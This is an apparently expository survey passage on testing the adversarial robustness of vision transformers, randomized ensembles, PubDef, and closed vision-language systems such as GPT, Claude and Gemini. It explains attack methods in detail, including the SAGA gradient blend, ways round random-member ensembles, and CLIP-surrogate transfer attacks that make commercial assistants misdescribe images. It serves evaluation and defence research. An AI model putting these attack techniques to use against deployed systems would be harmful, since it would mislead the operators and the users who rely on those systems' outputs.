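Mahmood and colleagues made the best-known black-box claim for vision transformers. Adversarial examples rarely transferred between their transformers and their BiTs, so they combined one of each in a system that picks one at random for every input. On ImageNet, the pair was the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and BiT-R152x4. Examples made on the transformer fool it every time but fool the BiT on only 26.3% of images, for an average success rate of (100% + 26.3%)/2, or about 63%. The pair therefore appears to have a robust accuracy of 37%,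 compared with 0% for the transformer alone.

They pointed out the flaw in this calculation themselves. Low transfer shows that an attack on one member usually misses the other. It doesn't show that no image fools both, and a white-box attacker can search for one directly. Their Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) does this by following a blend of the two gradients:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(w_C · ∇L_C + w_T · φ ⊙ ∇L_T)

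L_C and L_T are the losses of the CNN and the transformer, w_C and w_T are weights chosen by the attacker, and ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. The map φ combines the attention weights of all the transformer's layers to estimate how strongly it attends to each part of the image. Its values are never negative, so φ can't reverse the sign of the transformer's gradient. It shrinks the gradient where the transformer attends weakly, so the attack relies mainly on the CNN's gradient for those pixels.

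The weights on the two gradients matter because the gradients can differ greatly in size. Suppose that for one pixel value the CNN's gradient is +5 and the transformer's, after multiplication by φ, is −0.02. With equal weights, the CNN's gradient sets the sign of the blend. With weights of 0.0002 for the CNN and 0.9998 for the transformer, the blend is 0.001 − 0.020, so the transformer's gradient sets the sign. The CNN's gradient still sets it at pixels where the transformer's is relatively small, such as one where the CNN's is again +5 but the transformer's is only −0.0005.

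On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pair was ViT-L/16 and BiT-R101x3. The supplement gives these robust accuracies, where the ensemble's figure is the average of its members':

| Dataset | Weights | Transformer | BiT | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Equal | 94.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tuned | 27.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Equal | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuned | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
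| ImageNet | Equal | 56.7% | 0.2% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | Tuned | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |

(The main paper gives SAGA's success rate on ImageNet as 91.8%, which would leave 8.2% rather than 12.7%. The other two datasets agree.)

The ensemble keeps at most about a quarter of its accuracy against a white-box attacker, and less on the harder datasets. The true figures may be even lower, because SAGA is a fairly simple multi-step attack and its weights are probably not optimal.

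### The ensemble's black-box score

Mahmood and colleagues still claimed that the ensemble resists attackers who cannot see the weights. One of their two tests of this claim used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Under RayS, the ensemble's accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. If the single model was ViT-L/16, which scored 14.5% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on ImageNet, the ensemble scored about 81% and 58%.

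In the second test, the attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training images, labelled them by querying the ensemble, and used them to train a ViT-B/32 already pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ensemble was 57% accurate on adversarial examples made with this surrogate, 26.2 points higher than a single model. This attacker was a strong outsider, with far more data and access than many transfer tests allow.

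Even so, 57% accuracy is too high, judging by the paper's own transfer table. With the same budget, MIM examples from an ordinary ViT-B/32 fooled ViT-L/16 on 75.5% of images and BiT-R101x3 on 62.0%. An ensemble that picks between those two models at random would classify only about 31% of such examples correctly. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from separate sets of 1,000 images, but sampling error can't explain the 26-point gap between 31% and 57%. An outsider with the training data could have trained the ViT-B/32 surrogate without querying the ensemble.

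The RayS result has a different weakness. RayS searches for the point where the predicted label changes, but the ensemble's label can also change between two queries of the same image because a different member answered. Repeating each query would remove most of this confusion. If an image fools only one member, seven repeats have less than a 1% chance of all returning a wrong label. In the worst case, this reduces 10,000 queries to about 1,400 distinct trial images, which is still useful. Until someone runs RayS this way, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from low transfer and how much from random answers.

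Later attacks would probably lower the ensemble's score further. It was tested on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of about 16/255, and at that budget OPS with perspective warping now fools transformers on 82% to 94% of images using only a ResNet-50. Public weights are a bigger threat. On CIFAR-10, examples from an independently trained copy fooled ViT-L/16 on 89.6% of images and BiT-R101x3 on 100%. An attacker who downloaded the same pretrained models and fine-tuned a copy of each could run SAGA on the copies and might get close to the white-box result. The black-box claim therefore depends on outsiders not guessing which models are in the ensemble, but Mahmood and colleagues have published which ones it uses.

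### Training against public surrogates

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume a more limited attacker, who can download any public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it, but can't train a model or query the target repeatedly. They leave other attacks to measures such as secret weights, rate limits and monitoring.

The attacker picks only a public model and an attack method, so the problem becomes a game with a finite number of moves. PubDef trains the target on PGD examples from a few public models, chosen to cover different kinds of training: ordinary, adversarial under L-infinity, adversarial under L2, and training for resistance to noise and blur. For CIFAR-10, PubDef used one model of each kind. For the other datasets, it used three models because robust L2 models were hard to find. The examples never depend on the weights being trained, so they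 can be computed once in advance. Over 50 epochs, training takes about half as long as the adversarial training used for comparison.

They tested the result with 264 attacks, from 24 public models and 11 methods, and reported the lowest accuracy under any one of them. The public models included ViT, Swin and other transformers, but the defended models were a WideResNet and a ResNet-50, so these numbers don't establish how well a defended ViT would do:

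| Dataset | Training | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Sitawarin and colleagues report that white-box PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and they recommend PubDef only where the weights can stay secret.

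On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the lead over adversarial training is probably smaller than it looks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 used as the ImageNet baseline also seems to be one of the 24 public models, so the attacker could have computed examples on its exact weights. That would explain why its score of 36.2% is so close to the 35.0% that such a model keeps under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 baseline has the same problem. Operators who deploy a downloaded model do face that attack, but those who trained a private one would not. The CIFAR-10 baseline isn't on the list of public models, so the 20-point lead there is the fairest comparison.

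PubDef held up well against attacks it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the four combinations of model and method used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264 combinations. On ImageNet, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Attacking several public models together didn't help the attacker on CIFAR-10.

All 11 methods date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones such as OPS are the obvious next test. Another test could let the attacker train a model, which the current rules forbid. PubDef's code is public, so an outsider could train a second PubDef model and use it as the surrogate. Matching the surrogate to the target in this way helps against defended models.

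### Query attacks as a third test

Query-based attacks such as Square and RayS avoid the problem of choosing a surrogate. RayS tries patterns that move every pixel value up or down, measures how far it must scale each one before the label changes, and keeps those that need the least scaling.

An attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, such as RayS, can give a much tighter bound on robustness than transfer. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial examples transferred from BiT-R50x1 left the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 with 88.2% accuracy, while RayS left it with 25.9%. Under RayS, accuracy was only 3.3% for the 224-pixel version and 1.6% for ViT-B/16. A tester who could see only the predicted label for each image would have found that these models have little or no robustness at this budget.

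The cost is the number of queries. At 10,000 per image, a test on 1,000 images may need ten million, which is easy on a tester's own machine but slow and expensive on a paid service. It is also easy for an operator to notice. Smaller query budgets can miss a lot, as PubDef's CIFAR-10 results under Square show:

| Defence | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
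| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef with random noise on each input | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

PubDef scores 20 points higher than adversarial training on transferred examples but 58 points lower against an attack that makes 1,000 queries. The noise in the last row appears to fix this, but an attacker could send each query several times and average the answers, so the result needs an adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

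Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, reduce the number of queries to at most 100 by searching for edits to the background, the weather or the surface of objects. A language model generates the edits and an image editor applies them. The attack uses the target's confidence scores to find the edits that come closest to changing its prediction, then combines the best ones. A language model also checks that the main object is still there and the picture looks plausible. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of images for DeiT and 89.3% for Swin, and successful attacks took about 12 or 13 queries on average. Each image took 26 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

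These edits have no pixel budget, so the results do not bound R(ε) at 4/255 or any other ε. The attack also fooled Tramèr and co-authors' Inception ResNet v2 on 95.9% of images, but their paper did not claim that ensemble adversarial training protects against edits such as a change of weather. Passing a photograph through an image generator may be enough to fool some classifiers, so a useful control would be to request a neutral edit from the editor and count the resulting errors.

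### Closed vision-language systems

Systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept images and answer in text. In open systems of this kind, an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, converts the picture into tokens that a language model takes as input. The developers of closed systems don't publish their encoders, so outsiders can't run white-box tests on them. Most published robustness tests of closed systems therefore use transfer attacks.

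The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a public model with one encoder for images and another for captions, trained so that matching pairs get similar vectors. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image and perturbs the first until its vectors resemble the second's. If the attack transfers, the target system describes the second image instead of the first. In examples from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o described a monkey as a baseball player preparing to pitch, and Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite.

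Testing an attack on a captioning system involves judging how similar two captions are, whereas a classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 15 systems on 1,000 pairs of images, using three CLIP surrogates, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each system captioned both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate depends heavily on this cut-off. For example, if five captions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9, the success rate is 60% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 20% at 0.8.

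Results from M-Attack, an older method, seem to show that newer systems are more robust. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack with a single CLIP surrogate succeeded on 65% of images for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4.1, but only 34% for GPT-5-mini. The rate was 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Gemini 3 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) explicitly concludes that the GPT-5 series is more robust than GPT-4.1, after transferring altered image-caption pairs to small GPT models and asking whether each pair matched.

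A better attack on the same surrogates undermines that inference. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, ran M-Attack and their own O-Attack with the same three CLIP models:

| System | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of 10 commercial systems | 36.2% | 77.1% |

M-Attack matches only the final layer of the surrogate. Nie and colleagues found that some earlier layers of CLIP resemble the encoders of open vision-language systems more closely than the final layer does, so O-Attack matches several late layers at once. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. GPT-5.4 would have looked fairly robust under M-Attack, mostly because that attack focuses on one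 layer. Asking the systems to reason for longer didn't reliably help and sometimes made the errors worse.

Attackers keep applying these methods to new releases. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) targets GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its attack matches groups of similar patches as well as the whole image, and gives less weight to groups that have no good counterpart in the target image. The paper reports that this beats earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed systems.

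### An untargeted test with an uneven budget

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make captions wrong without choosing what they would say instead. With three CLIP surrogates and a stated budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 80.0% of images for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4.

The budget is an average over all pixels, however. The attack gives every pixel a base limit of 1.6/255 and divides the rest among regions according to their relevance to the image's caption. If the relevant region covered a fifth of the picture and the extra budget were spread evenly across it, each of its pixels could change by 1.6 + 6.4/0.2, or about 34 grey levels. These rates are therefore not comparable with results under an ordinary L-infinity limit of 8/255. The best earlier attack in the same test, VT-Attack, doesn't redistribute its budget this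 way, and it reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%. Those figures are safer to rely on, and they are high enough to show that small changes can mislead all three systems.

The same study helps explain why weaker attacks fail. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the fifth of image patches most important to each of several models. For a large CLIP and the open system LLaVA, the overlap was 0.112, measured as the patches on both lists divided by the patches on either. Two random fifths would overlap by about 0.111. An attack that concentrates on the patches important to CLIP may therefore mostly change patches outside LLaVA's most important fifth.

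Methods that transfer well between ViT classifiers also did badly here. Token gradient regularization fooled LLaVA on 35.6% of images and ignoring the attention gradients fooled it on 22.6%, compared with 46.0% for VT-Attack. This is probably because these methods mainly disturb the class token, while the language model relies on the patch tokens. A tester who used the best attack from the classifier literature would have overestimated LLaVA's robustness.

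### When the attack on a closed system fails

A successful attack proves a weakness in a closed system as well as in an open one, if the judge of the captions is reliable. Testers can check the judge by giving it captions of unaltered images and of images with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. Some of those captions will differ too, because these systems don't always describe a picture the same way twice.

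A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the system's encoder may be unlike CLIP, or the system may resize or compress the image and destroy the perturbation. Outsiders can't check this with a white-box attack, so the best substitute is to calibrate the transfer attack on open systems. Suppose a transfer attack fools an open system on 40% of images and a white-box attack with the same budget fools it on all of them. The transfer attack misses 60% of the vulnerable images, so a 20% success rate on a closed system would be poor evidence that the other 80% are safe. Calibrating on several open systems with different encoders gives a better estimate of how much the attack usually misses, but the closed system may still be unlike all of them.

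Attackers can also query the target, but the report should keep these attacks separate from pure transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) separates the two by defining two versions of its attack. One studies an independent open model to decide what to perturb, and the other queries the closed target. If the second succeeds much more often, the first failed partly because the open model was a poor stand-in. If both fail, there is stronger evidence that outsiders can't fool that version of the system with that number of queries. The developer has the weights and can resolve the remaining uncertainty with a white-box test.
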